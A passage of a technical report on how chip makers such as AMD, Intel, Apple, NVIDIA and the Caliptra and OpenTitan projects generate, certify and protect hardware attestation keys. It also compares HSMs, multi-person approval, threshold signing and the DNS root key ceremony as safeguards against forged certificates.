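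AMD therefore very likely keeps a secret for each chip, though it has not confirmed this inference in its specifications. The secret could be the root seed, or a later value from which AMD can derive the same attestation keys. AMD could also recompute every chip's seed from one master secret, in which case stealing that secret would expose all the seeds.

### Who holds the secrets behind a VLEK?

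AMD is explicit about keeping seeds for the VLEK, the cloud providers' alternative to the VCEK. AMD has a separate 256-bit seed for each combination of provider and processor family. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) explains how a machine gets its key:

1. The provider sends AMD the chip's identifier and firmware versions.
2. AMD's system applies a hash chain to the provider's seed to get a value for those versions. It encrypts this value with a transport key derived from a secret unique to the chip.
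3. The provider loads the encrypted value onto the chip, whose firmware can then sign reports with the VLEK.

The VLEK's certificate names the provider, and a separate intermediate key, the AMD SEV-VLEK Key, signs it.

Under this arrangement AMD holds the seed, which is the most sensitive material because it gives the VLEK for every firmware version. The provider handles only an encrypted value, which is useless without the chip's own secret. The transport key also suggests that AMD keeps a secret for each chip, though AMD could have stored that key without keeping the root seed.

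The VLEK makes a single broken chip more dangerous. AMD defines it as unique to a provider and a firmware version, so all of a provider's machines in the same processor family sign with the same key if they run the same firmware. A thief who extracted the key from one machine could forge reports for the others. A cloud company insider who repeated Shen and Qin's attack on one Milan server could presumably decrypt the value that AMD had sent for that server.

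Some customers can avoid the shared key by using Amazon's Dedicated Hosts, which are physical servers reserved for one customer. According to AWS's *AMD SEV-SNP for Amazon EC2 instances*, Amazon's cloud signs reports with the chip's own VCEK on these hosts and with a VLEK on servers that several customers share.

### Apple and Caliptra collect public keys

Apple's process for its consumer devices doesn't require Apple to keep a copy of each chip's secret. *Attestation process security* explains that the Secure Enclave, the security processor in an Apple chip, generates a Silicon Identity Key. Apple collects only the public key during manufacture and issues a certificate for it. When the owner activates the device, Apple checks that the device's Secure Enclave has the matching private key.

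The Silicon Identity Key stays the same for the life of the device, so Apple doesn't have to compute a new one after a firmware patch. The device includes hashes of its current firmware in each attestation. If the requester wants to know the software version, Apple's servers compare the hashes with records of the software Apple has built. The servers also check that the device's component identifiers match the manufacturing records.

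A thief who copied these records could not sign anything in a device's name. Someone who could change them might do more harm, perhaps by adding a fake device's public key, so Apple has to protect the records against tampering. A design that relies on retained secrets has to prevent copying as well as tampering. The disadvantage of Apple's method is that its servers must take part whenever a device needs a new attestation certificate.

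Each Caliptra chip provides a certificate signing request in the factory, containing the public half of its permanent identity key. The vendor can certify this key without knowing the chip's secret. However, a vendor that injected the device secret from outside could have kept a copy, and the public key in the request would look the same either way.

### Can outsiders check that a secret is gone?

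A chip's behavior, certificate and reports are the same whether or not its manufacturer has a copy of its secret, and a laboratory that took the chip apart could not tell whether a database elsewhere held one. An auditor could watch Intel's equipment delete a key and search the systems that Intel made available, but could not rule out an earlier copy in a backup or a log. Intel's claim to have erased the sealing keys may well be true, but outsiders cannot prove it.

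It is easier to detect that a company has kept a chip's secret than to detect that it has erased it. If a company can certify a chip's key before any chip has computed that key, the company probably has a secret for that chip, but a company that never issues such a certificate may still have a copy.

On-chip generation is easier to audit because the secret should never leave the chip. An auditor can look for any circuit or command that would let it out. Anyone can do this with Caliptra's published design, and a laboratory could dismantle a few finished chips to check whether they match the design. The laboratory could not inspect the chip in a particular server without destroying it.

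A manufacturer might also be able to recover a secret after deleting its copy. Positive Technologies found that the start-up code of Intel's security controller normally blocks access to the fuse secrets but allows it when a special debugging module is used. The researchers concluded that Intel's engineers could use this module to extract the secrets from any machine they could access locally, and possibly remotely. They had never seen the module, and their finding concerns the controller's own secrets, not the root sealing key. Still, an audit to check that a manufacturer had erased its secrets would have to cover debugging tools as well as databases.

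### What could a thief do with the stored secrets?

A database of every chip's secret would let a thief forge reports for any chip the manufacturer has made, and it could be small. At 32 bytes each, the secrets of a million chips take up 32 megabytes.

A firmware update would not repair the damage, so the manufacturer would have to revoke the certificates of all the affected chips, and cloud companies would have to replace the hardware. RSA faced a similar problem in 2011, when intruders stole the seed records for its SecurID login tokens.

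To read anyone's prompts, the thief would still have to get users' devices to connect to a machine the thief controls. This is hard for an outsider but easy for the company that runs the service, which already receives every connection. If a dishonest operator obtained the secrets, attestation would no longer protect users from that operator.

Saved data could be at risk too. Intel's separation of its two root secrets helps protect it, because an enclave's storage keys also depend on the sealing key and cannot be derived from the provisioning key alone. AMD's firmware lets a virtual machine derive encryption keys from the VCEK. If AMD retains enough to compute the VCEK, and the other inputs to the calculation are not secret, someone who stole AMD's records could also derive those encryption keys.

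An HSM can make such a theft much harder. AMD's service only has to give out certificates and encrypted VLEK values, so an HSM could compute each private key internally and never release it unencrypted. AMD's specifications don't state whether its HSMs work this way, or whether readable copies of the seeds exist anywhere else.

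## How can factories certify new hardware without exposing the root key?

A manufacturer that destroys an issuing key protects it from theft but can no longer certify new chips under it. If the manufacturer keeps the key, an intruder or a dishonest employee might find a way to sign with it. The manufacturer can reduce this risk because a production line needs one signature per chip and never needs to read the key. The issuing key can therefore stay inside an HSM, and the root key can stay away from the factory altogether.

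Destroying a key also ends the manufacturer's ability to revoke certificates with it. Richardson (2026), in *A Taxonomy of operational security considerations for manufacturer installed keys*, a draft from the Internet Research Task Force, explains that revocation lists expire and need fresh signatures. After the last list expires, a user's device that requires a current list will reject every certificate, including genuine ones. A manufacturer can prevent this by authorizing a different key to sign revocation lists, but not certificates, before destroying the original key.

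According to Richardson, some organizations deliberately destroy a root key after using it to certify enough intermediate keys to last for the root's expected life. Someone then has to guard those intermediate keys for years, including those that no factory needs yet.

The more common approach is to keep the root key in an HSM with no network connection and use it only to certify intermediate keys, which stay online and sign every day. Richardson says that using an offline key takes days, and possibly weeks or months if several people must unlock the storage, and warns that staff who need signatures sooner may build workarounds. Entrust (2026), a company that sells HSMs, points out that no rule requires a root to be offline and that the certificate chain has the same structure either way. A user's device therefore cannot use the chain to check whether the root key was kept offline.

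### Five arrangements compared

| Arrangement | What a thief gains | What revocation costs | How production resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One root key, always online | The ability to certify any fake chip or new intermediate key | Every chip the company has made | Users' devices must first receive a new root |
| Offline root, one intermediate key per factory | Unlimited fakes in one factory's name | Every chip that factory has made | The root certifies a new intermediate key |
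| Intermediate keys destroyed after each production run | Unlimited fakes, if the thief copies the key during the run | The chips from that run | The factory moves to a new intermediate key |
| Offline signing in batches after assembly | From a break-in at the factory, only a chance to slip false public keys into a batch | The false certificates, if the company can identify them | The company signs the next batch after fixing the weakness |
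| A new root for each hardware generation | Unlimited fakes of one generation | Every chip of that generation | Users' devices must first receive a new root |

Manufacturers can combine these arrangements, as AMD does with its separate root and intermediate key for each processor family. Separate roots limit the damage only if users' devices eventually stop accepting old hardware. Until then, a thief with an old root key can pretend to have an old processor.

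With offline batches, the issuing key and the factory never share a network. The factory collects public keys from finished chips, sends them as a file, and later receives the certificates. At a million chips a year, a weekly file would hold about 19,000 public keys in less than two megabytes. If the issuing key leaked, though, the company would have to revoke everything it had signed, just as with an online key.

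Batch signing also means the assembly line doesn't have to wait for each certificate, a delay that Richardson says worries production managers. Batch signing suits a permanent identity key, which needs only one certificate in the chip's life, better than it suits AMD's VCEK, because AMD may have to certify a new VCEK years after the chip left the factory.

### A worked example: one million chips a year

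Suppose a company makes one million chips a year, spread evenly over four factories, and gives each factory a new intermediate key every month. The number of genuine chips under each key is

1,000,000 ÷ 4 ÷ 12 ≈ 20,800

A thief who copies one of these keys can certify far more than 20,800 fakes. Nothing in a signature counts the signatures before it, so the thief can go on certifying fakes until users' devices learn that the company has revoked the intermediate key. Batch size limits the number of genuine chips that stop working when that happens:

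| How often each factory gets a new key | Genuine chips per key | Forgeries possible before revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | 250,000 | Unlimited |
| Every month | About 20,800 | Unlimited |
| Every week | About 4,800 | Unlimited |

Smaller batches still improve security indirectly, because a company can revoke a key on suspicion of theft if it would lose only 4,800 chips. If it would lose 250,000, it might wait for proof while the forgeries continue.

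Destroying old keys limits how many an intruder can find. After five years, the four factories will have used 240 intermediate keys. If the company keeps them all in one place, a single break-in could force it to revoke the certificates of five million chips. If it destroys each key at the end of the month, an intruder can find only the four current ones, which have certified at most about 83,000 chips.

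Monthly keys require 48 new intermediate certificates a year. The company could use the offline root key every month, which gives more people more chances to misuse it, or it could certify a year's keys in one session and then guard the unused ones.

A further level of intermediate keys avoids this choice. Silicon Labs, which makes small processors for connected devices, describes its system in *Secure Identification using MCU Device Certificates*. Its root key certifies a permanent key for each factory, the factory key certifies a new key for each production batch, and the batch key certifies the devices. The root key can stay offline when a new batch starts. The factory key needs especially good protection, because a thief could use it to certify any number of new batch keys.

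Silicon Labs also puts a batch number in every device certificate, so anyone can see which devices a revocation affects. The company keeps the batch keys in its own HSM and does not say in its description whether it destroys them when a batch ends.

### Backdated certificates

Certificate dates can't distinguish genuine chips from fakes after a signing key is stolen, because whoever has the key writes the date. If a factory keeps its March key, a thief could copy it in June and the manufacturer might not discover the theft until July. The manufacturer could keep the genuine chips working by telling users' devices to accept only certificates dated March, but the devices would also accept the thief's fakes, which could all be dated 14 March and carry valid signatures.

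Device certificates have to last as long as the hardware, so expiry dates don't solve the problem. Silicon Labs' certificates are valid for 100 years. The specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, describes Caliptra's permanent identity certificate as non-renewable (OCP, 2025).

The certificate for the intermediate key's public half must also stay valid for as long as the chips are in service. If it expired after a month, a user's device that checked every date in the chain would reject chips that still worked. A "short-lived" intermediate key therefore means that the manufacturer soon destroys the private half.

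If the manufacturer records each genuine certificate when issuing it, that record can be used to reject fakes that a thief later signs with the stolen key and backdates. After a theft, users' devices could accept the recorded certificates and reject all others from the same key, so the genuine chips could stay in use. An ordinary revocation list cannot do this, because it has to list the bad certificates and the manufacturer does not know which fakes the thief has signed. For one monthly batch, a record containing a 32-byte hash of each certificate would take up about 670 kilobytes.

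The thief must not be able to add fake certificates to the record. The manufacturer could publish a single hash of the whole record at the end of March, since any later addition would change the hash. But this would not expose a false certificate that the manufacturer was tricked into issuing during March, because that certificate would already be in the record.

AMD would find it harder to close such a list because it issues new VCEK certificates throughout a chip's life. It could instead publish a list of the identifiers of the chips it has made. A thief could still use a real chip's identifier in a false certificate, so users' devices would also need a way to check the public key.

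### NVIDIA: several intermediate keys for each facility

NVIDIA (2026) describes a four-level chain for its switch trays, the units that connect the GPUs in a rack to one another. The GPUs have a separate chain of their own. The switch-tray chain works as follows:

1. The NVIDIA Identity Root signs its own certificate and certifies the key at level 2. An internal NVIDIA service stores and manages it.
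2. An intermediate key for this type of identity certifies the facility keys. NVIDIA keeps it at its headquarters.
3. A provisioning facility key certifies individual trays. Each manufacturing facility has several of these keys.
4. The Initial Attestation Key signs the tray's attestation reports. It is inside the tray's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard type of security chip.

If someone stole a facility key, NVIDIA could revoke it and certify a replacement from headquarters without using the root key. The other facilities could continue working. The disruption from revocation would depend on how many trays the stolen key had certified. NVIDIA's description of the chain doesn't include a limit on that number or a schedule for replacing the keys.

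The TPM also has an endorsement key, which can only decrypt and is certified by the TPM's own manufacturer. A facility can use this key to check a tray by encrypting a random number that only the genuine TPM can recover. NVIDIA says the key is for proving ownership of the TPM but does not describe the check its facilities perform.

NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists the certificates for the trays in its newer Vera Rubin systems: one root, one intermediate for the product, and four lower intermediates numbered 01, 02, 10 and 17. The gaps in the numbering suggest that NVIDIA has created other intermediates or reserved numbers for them.

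A factory may need to add only one certificate to each device. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the top three certificates for its ConnectX-9 network adapter are part of the device's standard software image. The fourth is specific to the individual adapter, and the factory stores it in write-protected memory. The adapter generates two more each time it starts.

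### Requests for chips that do not exist

A dishonest factory can obtain a false certificate without stealing a key. It can generate a key pair on a laptop, put the public key in a certificate signing request and send the request to the issuer along with those from real chips.

Checking the request's signature doesn't prevent this. The Open Compute Project explains in a draft standard on device identity that an ordinary request is signed only with the private key matching the public key it names. The signature shows that the sender has the private key, but not where that key is stored.

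In the draft's solution, the chip signs the whole request with a key the issuer already recognizes and includes a random number from the issuer so nobody can replay an old request. This works well when a chip needs an additional certificate. But a new chip has no recognized key yet, so a factory needs other evidence that the first request came from real hardware.

### OpenTitan: an issuer inside an untrusted factory

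OpenTitan, an open-source security chip design, gets this evidence from a secret that the chip receives earlier in production. Two outside companies may handle the chip before it is finished. A foundry makes the silicon wafers, and a test contractor packages and tests the individual chips. OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* does not rely on either company to keep device secrets or issuing keys confidential.

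Besides the chips, the only equipment on the factory floor trusted with secrets is a provisioning appliance, a local server with an HSM attached. The appliance runs only signed software. It must prove its identity to a cloud service before the service sends it the encrypted secrets it needs for signing with an intermediate key.

OpenTitan's *Provisioning System* (2025) sets out the later steps:

1. During wafer testing, the test machine gets a 256-bit authentication secret from the appliance and passes it to the chip. It also passes on two less sensitive passwords that control the chip's test modes.
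2. At final test, the machine uses these passwords to unlock the chip, loads set-up firmware and then moves the chip into its production state. This disables the debugging and test connections. Only afterwards does the chip receive or generate its device secrets.
3. The chip prepares the contents of its certificates and signs them with a key derived from the authentication secret.
4. The test machine forwards the result to the appliance, which checks the chip's signature, issues the certificates and sends them back.

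The test contractor passes messages in both directions but cannot fake a request from a nonexistent chip, because it has no authentication secret for one. This assumes, as OpenTitan states, that the foundry and the test contractor are not colluding. The wafer-testing machine handles the authentication secret, so someone there could copy it. An accomplice at final test, or the same company if it performs both stages, could then use the copy to authenticate a request for a key on a laptop.

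Test modes create another risk because engineers sometimes have to reopen them when a customer returns a faulty chip. OpenTitan gives each chip a different password for this and stores only a hash of it on the chip. The appliance doesn't keep the password, and the saved copy is encrypted, with the private key needed to decrypt it held in an offline HSM. A test contractor therefore cannot collect passwords during production and use them later on chips in customers' servers.

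An issuer in the factory keeps certification close to the production line, and OpenTitan requires the appliance to cope with an unstable outside connection. But the intermediate key is then used in a building that another company controls, so its safety depends on the HSM. NXP, another chip maker, offers a smaller version of this setup, and its *User Guide* describes a smart card that acts as the HSM for customers who don't trust the factories that make their products.

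### Caliptra: three choices of issuer

Caliptra's first version did not protect signing requests on their way to the issuer. OCP warns that an attacker in the supply chain could replace a chip's request with one of their own. In version 2.0, the chip attaches a code that lets the issuer detect a substitution.

The factory sequence in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* depends on fuses that record the chip's stage of production. The chip can never return to an earlier stage.

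1. The tester moves the chip from its raw state to a test state, writes the passwords for later stages into its fuses and checks that the chip works.
2. The tester moves the chip to the manufacturing state, where the device secret goes into the fuses.
3. The chip computes its permanent identity key and produces a signing request. It attaches an HMAC, a check value that only someone with a particular secret key can compute.
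4. The tester sends the request and the HMAC to an HSM, which should be on an isolated network. The HSM checks the HMAC before it signs the certificate.
5. The tester moves the chip to its production state, which closes the debugging access used in the factory.

Anyone who obtained the HMAC key could get a laptop's key certified as a Caliptra chip's. The HMAC key therefore needs almost as much protection as the issuing key, although a thief would also have to get the false request to the HSM.

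The issuer may be the chip's vendor or its buyer. Trippel, Munjal and colleagues, in *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, a presentation by Google and Microsoft engineers, describe three scenarios:

| Scenario | Who collects the signing requests | Who certifies the chips, and when |
|---|---|---|
| A company makes chips for its own servers | The company | The company, during production or later from a secure database |
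| A vendor makes chips for one buyer | The vendor, which sends them securely to the buyer | The buyer, when the chips arrive |
| A vendor makes chips for general sale | The vendor | The vendor, before shipping |

When the buyer certifies the chips, the factory doesn't need an issuing key. A vendor that secretly made extra chips could not get certificates for them, as long as the buyer certified only the chips it received.

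However, the buyer may be the cloud company itself. If users' devices accept certificates from that company alone, it can certify a key stored on a laptop. Requiring a certificate from an independent vendor avoids this, but the vendor must then be able to issue certificates as fast as it makes the hardware.

### Intel: certificates from outside the factory

Intel has published a process in which the test contractor never has an issuing key. Chowdhury, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), who work at Intel, describe the following steps:

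1. The contractor tests the chips while each one gets its key pair. The private key can come from a PUF, from the chip's random number generator or from the Intel Key Generation Facility. The contractor reads each public key.
2. The contractor lists the public keys and chip identifiers in a manifest. It signs this file with a key that the recipient already trusts, and sends it to a separate certificate generation facility.
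3. The facility creates a signing request for each public key and passes it to an issuer. The issuer's certificate can lead back to a root whose HSMs are in a secure facility with no network connection, or the customer can supply the issuer.
4. The certificates return to the contractor, which writes them into the chips, usually in fuses. The contractor then disables access to the certificate storage.

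The files sent back to the contractor contain only public keys and certificates, so Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that using an outside factory for the final step adds no risk of exposing manufacturing secrets.

The contractor has the key that signs manifests. The facility creates the signing requests from the public keys in the manifest, so the requests contain no proof from the chips. A contractor could presumably add a laptop's public key to the manifest and get it certified, unless the facility had an independent way to detect the added key. Chowdhury and colleagues do not describe such a check.

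If Intel generated the keys in advance, the check would be easy, because the facility could reject any public key that Intel had not supplied. But users would then have to trust Intel not to keep copies of the private keys. If the chip generates its own keys, users depend more on the contractor to report the right public keys.

This process is for device certificates in general. Chowdhury and colleagues do not link it to the PCK certificates that Intel's TDX relies on, so it is not evidence of how Intel certifies its server processors.

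### Limits on what a factory can obtain

A factory might also make more chips than its customer ordered, or report working chips as faulty, and sell the extras. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists unauthorized production among the risks of global supply chains, in a passage that Chowdhury and colleagues quote. The main loss is commercial, because an extra chip made to the same design would protect a user's prompt as well as any other, unless the factory had altered it or copied its secret. A certificate for a key on a laptop is much more dangerous to users, because no protected hardware is involved.

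An issuer can limit both by setting a quota. In the worked example, the company might allow each factory 21,000 certificates a month for its roughly 20,800 chips, leaving about 200 for chips that need a second attempt. The issuer would have to keep the count where the factory could not reset it. It would also have to raise the quota when more chips than expected passed their tests, or production would stop.

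A quota would cut over-production to a small amount but would do little about false certificates, because a dishonest cloud operator needs only one. It would also have no effect on a thief who has copied the issuing key, since the thief can sign without asking the issuer.

Comparing the number of chips a factory delivered with the number of certificates it obtained can expose a single false certificate. If it delivered 20,800 chips and obtained 20,801 certificates, one certificate needs an explanation. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Infusing Trust Into The Supply Chain*, Tom Katsioulas, who runs Archon Design Solutions, proposes issuing a new certificate at every hand-off, from wafer to individual chip to package to circuit board. Each certificate would refer to the one before it, so an issuer could refuse to certify a packaged chip that had no earlier record. These checks are useful only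 if different organizations supply the records, because a factory that controls all of them could invent a chip's whole history.

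## What do hardware security modules and multi-person approval prevent?

A hardware security module (HSM) should stop anyone from copying a signing key, and requiring a quorum to approve its use should stop anyone from using it alone. A manufacturer with both safeguards can still certify a key that came from a laptop if the approvers believe it came from a chip.

### How an HSM handles a key

An HSM is a small computer in a protective case, with its own firmware, memory and random number generator. When an operator requests a new key, the HSM generates the private half inside the case and gives out only the public half. To get a signature, an outside computer usually sends the HSM a hash of the certificate rather than the certificate itself. The HSM checks that authorized people have unlocked the key and that the key's settings allow this kind of signature, then returns the signature.

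People unlock the key with smart cards, PINs, passwords or a combination. The HSM can log who unlocked the key and each signature that followed. But a log of hashes doesn't show what the certificates contained, so an issuer that wants to audit its signatures must also keep every certificate, preferably where the HSM's operators cannot edit them.

Better-protected HSMs immediately erase their unencrypted keys when sensors detect someone opening the case. A false alarm also erases the keys, and every HSM eventually wears out, so the owner needs a backup. To make one, the HSM encrypts the signing key with a second key, often called a master key, and exports the result. Anyone who obtains both the encrypted backup and the master key can recover the signing key without touching the original HSM.

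Matter, an industry standard for smart-home devices, has public rules for backing up signing keys. Each Matter device carries a factory certificate showing that it is genuine, much as a server chip does. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *PKI Certificate Policy* (2024) allows the issuers of these certificates to export a signing key only to back it up. They must keep at least one copy off site and protect every copy to the same standard as the original.

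### What FIPS 140-3 certification covers

Buyers usually judge an HSM by its level under FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for cryptographic devices. Accredited laboratories test each product, and a joint US and Canadian program validates the results. The requirements below combine summaries from *FIPS 140-3 overview* (2019), by the testing laboratory atsec, and *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), AMD's guide for designers who use one of its chips.

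| Level | Operator login | Physical protection | Abnormal voltage or temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | By role or as an individual | Opaque casing that shows signs of tampering | No requirement |
| 3 | As an individual | Strong casing, with erasure of keys if someone opens a cover or door | Built-in protection or laboratory testing |
| 4 | With several factors, such as a card and a PIN | Detection and erasure across the whole casing | Built-in protection, plus defences against deliberately induced faults |

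A higher level doesn't make signatures stronger, because the cryptographic techniques are identical at all four levels, according to ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), the newest edition of the international standard behind FIPS 140-3. Higher levels mostly add protection against someone who steals the HSM or attacks it physically, and do little to stop an employee who is allowed to log in.

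NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), the text of the US standard FIPS 140-3, states that conformance "is not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure". It leaves the operator to decide whether the protection is adequate. The laboratory tests a device, so its certificate doesn't cover who holds the smart cards, where the backups are or whether anyone checks the requests.

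The level an issuer chooses also depends on what it can buy. The organization that runs the internet's root naming key used to require level 4 under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, but now also accepts level 3 under FIPS 140-3. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) notes that devices certified under older standards are becoming scarce and that the change allows more suppliers. The Connectivity Standards Alliance requires level 3 for Matter's root issuers and level 2 for its intermediates, and accepts a different certification in place of either.

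### Two people, two cards or two shares

Companies use phrases like "two-person control" for arrangements that give quite different protection.

The simplest form of multi-person approval is a rule that nobody may be alone with the HSM. A second person who understands what is happening on the screen can raise the alarm, but no technical control prevents the first person from signing if they have all the credentials.

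An HSM can instead refuse to unlock a key until several people, called a quorum, have presented their credentials. The complete key is still inside the HSM, and once the key is unlocked, the HSM may sign any number of requests. The Connectivity Standards Alliance lets an online issuer leave its key active indefinitely after the quorum has unlocked it. The quorum then controls when signing starts but does not approve each certificate.

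Secret sharing divides a key, or a password that unlocks it, into parts. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. A computer picks a random slope, say 5, and uses the line y = 7 + 5x. The first holder gets the line's height at x = 1, which is 12, the second gets 17 at x = 2, and the third gets 22 at x = 3. The first two holders can subtract 12 from 17 to get the slope, then subtract the slope from 12 to recover 7. Someone with only one point could draw a line through it from any starting value. Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that a single share reveals nothing about the secret. The secret is at risk when the holders combine their shares, because the computer that combines them can copy it.

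Threshold signing avoids this step, because each holder's device uses its share to compute part of a signature. RSA, a common signature method, shows how this can work. An RSA signature on a number h is h^d mod N, where d is the private key and N is public. If two devices hold d₁ and d₂, and d = d₁ + d₂, then

(h^d₁ × h^d₂) mod N = h^(d₁ + d₂) mod N = h^d mod N

Each device computes one factor, and anyone can multiply the two. The result is an ordinary signature, so users' devices need no new software. The two devices must also generate the key jointly, because if one machine creates d and then splits it, the whole key has existed on that machine.

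| Control | Where the whole key exists | What one dishonest holder could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Two people in the room | In the HSM | Sign, if that person has every credential |
| Two credentials to activate | In the HSM | Misuse the key after a colleague has helped unlock it |
| A key split into shares | On the machine that combines the shares | Copy the key, if that person controls the machine |
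| Threshold signing | Nowhere, if the devices generated it jointly | Mislead the other holders or refuse to take part |

An issuer can combine HSMs with multi-person approval. For Matter, the Connectivity Standards Alliance requires two people for physical access to the HSM. If an issuer uses secret sharing, signing an issuer's certificate takes at least three shares. The Alliance also allows multi-person control through encrypted video and shared desktop sessions, so the people involved don't always have to be in the same room.

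### A root key ceremony

The Domain Name System (DNS), which translates internet names into addresses, has a particularly well-documented key ceremony. Its root key signs the keys that sign the top level of the system, as a chip maker's root key signs its intermediate keys. The rules come mainly from the *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) of IANA, the organization that manages the root. Seven outsiders, called crypto officers, each control one smart card, and three cards activate the HSM.

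1. Staff write a script that lists every action. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) shows that the script includes the time and a witness's initials.
2. The ceremony administrator and an internal witness enter together. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure*, the administrator may pass through the first three security zones alone, but not into the ceremony room or the safe room.
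3. They take out the HSM, a laptop and a read-only disc containing the laptop's operating system. In Packet Clearing House's *DNSSEC Key Ceremony Script* (2017), from a different DNS operator, the administrator reads out the numbers on the sealed bags and an outside witness compares them with the previous ceremony's record. A mismatch would suggest that someone had opened a bag or swapped the equipment.
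4. The officers collect their smart cards from deposit boxes. Each box needs the officer's own key and a second key that the administrator holds.
5. Three officers insert their cards into the HSM one at a time. Enough of them must stay in the room for as long as it is active.
6. If the ceremony is to create a key, the HSM generates it and exports encrypted copies for each secure facility, on two smart cards or two backup HSMs. If the ceremony is to sign something, the participants first compare a hash of the request with the expected one.
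7. Staff shut down the HSM and seal the equipment in numbered bags. The equipment goes back into the safe, and the cards go back into the deposit boxes.

A chip maker creating a root would follow much the same steps and would probably certify its first intermediate keys before closing the session. For Matter's issuers, an independent third party must either watch the key's creation or examine the signed record afterwards. IANA also lets the public watch. *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) includes the recording of a live broadcast from Culpeper, Virginia, on 30 April. The agenda that day included destroying two old HSMs.

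Staff cannot put a new DNS root key into service until every backup has reached its facility. If they lose track of one backup in transit, IANA treats the key as compromised and never uses it.

A false signature made with the DNS root key soon expires, because IANA limits each signature's validity to 21 days. But chip certificates last for years, so a single false signature from a chip maker could remain useful until someone discovers it and revokes the certificate.

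### Theft against loss

A quorum that is harder to corrupt is also harder to assemble. Suppose each of three holders has a 1% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. Two or more of them are corrupt with probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298, or about 0.03%

All three are corrupt with probability 0.01³, or 0.0001%. Now suppose each holder is unavailable 10% of the time. A two-of-three quorum fails to form when at least two are missing:

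3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%

A three-of-three quorum fails when anyone is missing, which has probability 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The same method gives figures for the quorums of seven that IANA uses:

| Quorum | Corrupt holders can use the key | Quorum fails to form |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1% | 10% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| Three of three | 0.0001% | 27% |
| Three of seven | 0.003% | 0.02% |
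| Five of seven | 0.0000002% | 2.6% |

Adding holders makes it possible to raise the approval threshold and still tolerate absences. A three-of-seven scheme requires one more approver than two-of-three, yet it still works with four holders absent instead of one. It also means more people to vet, train and bring together.

IANA requires three of seven outsiders for routine signing. Recovering the master key that decrypts the backups takes five of seven shares, held by a different group of outsiders. Those five people couldn't recover the signing key alone, because the encrypted backups are in the facilities' safes. Once a year, IANA asks each person in this group to prove they still have their share. If three shares were lost, the remaining four couldn't recover the master key, although staff could still copy it from a working HSM.

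Missing one meeting may only mean a postponement, but permanent loss is more serious. Entrust's *Offline Certification Authority Best Practices* (2026) puts a root key's typical life at 20 years, with at least three hardware replacements, one hardware failure and two changes of operating system. Entrust recommends backing up the components separately, so that staff can rebuild the issuer on new equipment without having to restore an old computer. The company stopped selling one of its own HSM models in 2025, with no replacement due until 2027.

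A manufacturer can also reduce its dependence on one HSM without copying a key. Caliptra can require LMS signatures on its firmware. LMS joins many one-time keys under a single public key, and using any of them twice could let an attacker forge a signature. An old backup is therefore dangerous, because it may record a used key as unused. *Strengthening the Fundamental Security Pillars for Caliptra*, from Thales, another HSM vendor, cites a recommendation to create the keys on several HSMs in different places. If one HSM fails, the others still have unused keys.

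IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) treats a lost key and a compromised key as separate emergencies, and lists stolen equipment under both. For a chip maker, the theft of a root key is usually worse than its loss. After a loss, existing chips keep working and the company can introduce a new root for new hardware, though it may be unable to sign revocation lists for the old root. After a theft, users' devices have to stop trusting the root and every chip certified under it. Chip makers therefore have reason to set a high approval threshold for the root key and to keep good backups of the intermediate keys that production depends on.

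Planning for unavailable holders can weaken the quorum. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025), if the outside crypto officers cannot attend and a deadline is close, staff film themselves drilling open the deposit boxes. The cards inside all have the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes in its policy. IANA staff could therefore activate the key without any of the crypto officers. The three-of-seven rule does not make secret misuse impossible, though the cameras, witnesses and damaged boxes would make it difficult.

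### When the holders aren't independent

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if one holder's corruption doesn't make another's more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a single event also has a 0.5% chance of compromising all three holders at once. The chance of misuse becomes about 0.53% if two of the three holders must approve, and 0.50% if all three must. Requiring the third holder then cuts the risk by only about 6%, compared with about 300-fold without the shared event.

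A shared employer makes such an event likely. An employee who would report a stranger for offering a bribe may still follow a director's instruction, particularly if the director calls it urgent and colleagues have already agreed. Apple, for instance, divides approval among a quorum of three teams, all within the company.

Shared software has a similar effect. If three people use the same laptop to check what they are approving, malware on it can deceive all three. BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes* makes this point about the DNS root, where seven cardholders following one mistaken script would not be judging independently. IANA chooses its crypto officers from separate organizations unconnected with those that run the root, which helps against pressure from an employer but not against a faulty script.

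Buying HSMs from two manufacturers is a partial remedy. If either model can sign alone, production can continue when a design flaw disables one, but a thief needs to defeat only one of the two designs. Using two models improves protection against theft only if every signature requires both, which threshold signing could enforce.

A single court order to a manufacturer may also require all its employees in the quorum to comply, because the order applies to the company.

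### False signatures from an uncopied key

The main objection to relying on hardware security modules (HSMs) is that an attacker may not need to copy the signing key. An HSM will certify a key held on a laptop instead of in the genuine hardware if the request comes through the normal channel. The issuer can at least search its records for the false certificate, whereas the thieves who stole a Microsoft signing key in 2023 could sign without going through the issuer.

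Someone can deceive an honest quorum with a misleading request. Its members see a file name and a hash, and neither shows whether a public key came from a real chip. They need to recompute the hash on a separate machine and confirm the request with its sender through another channel. For the DNS root, IANA requires proof linking newly submitted keys to the previous set, or confirmation from recognized representatives of the submitting organization.

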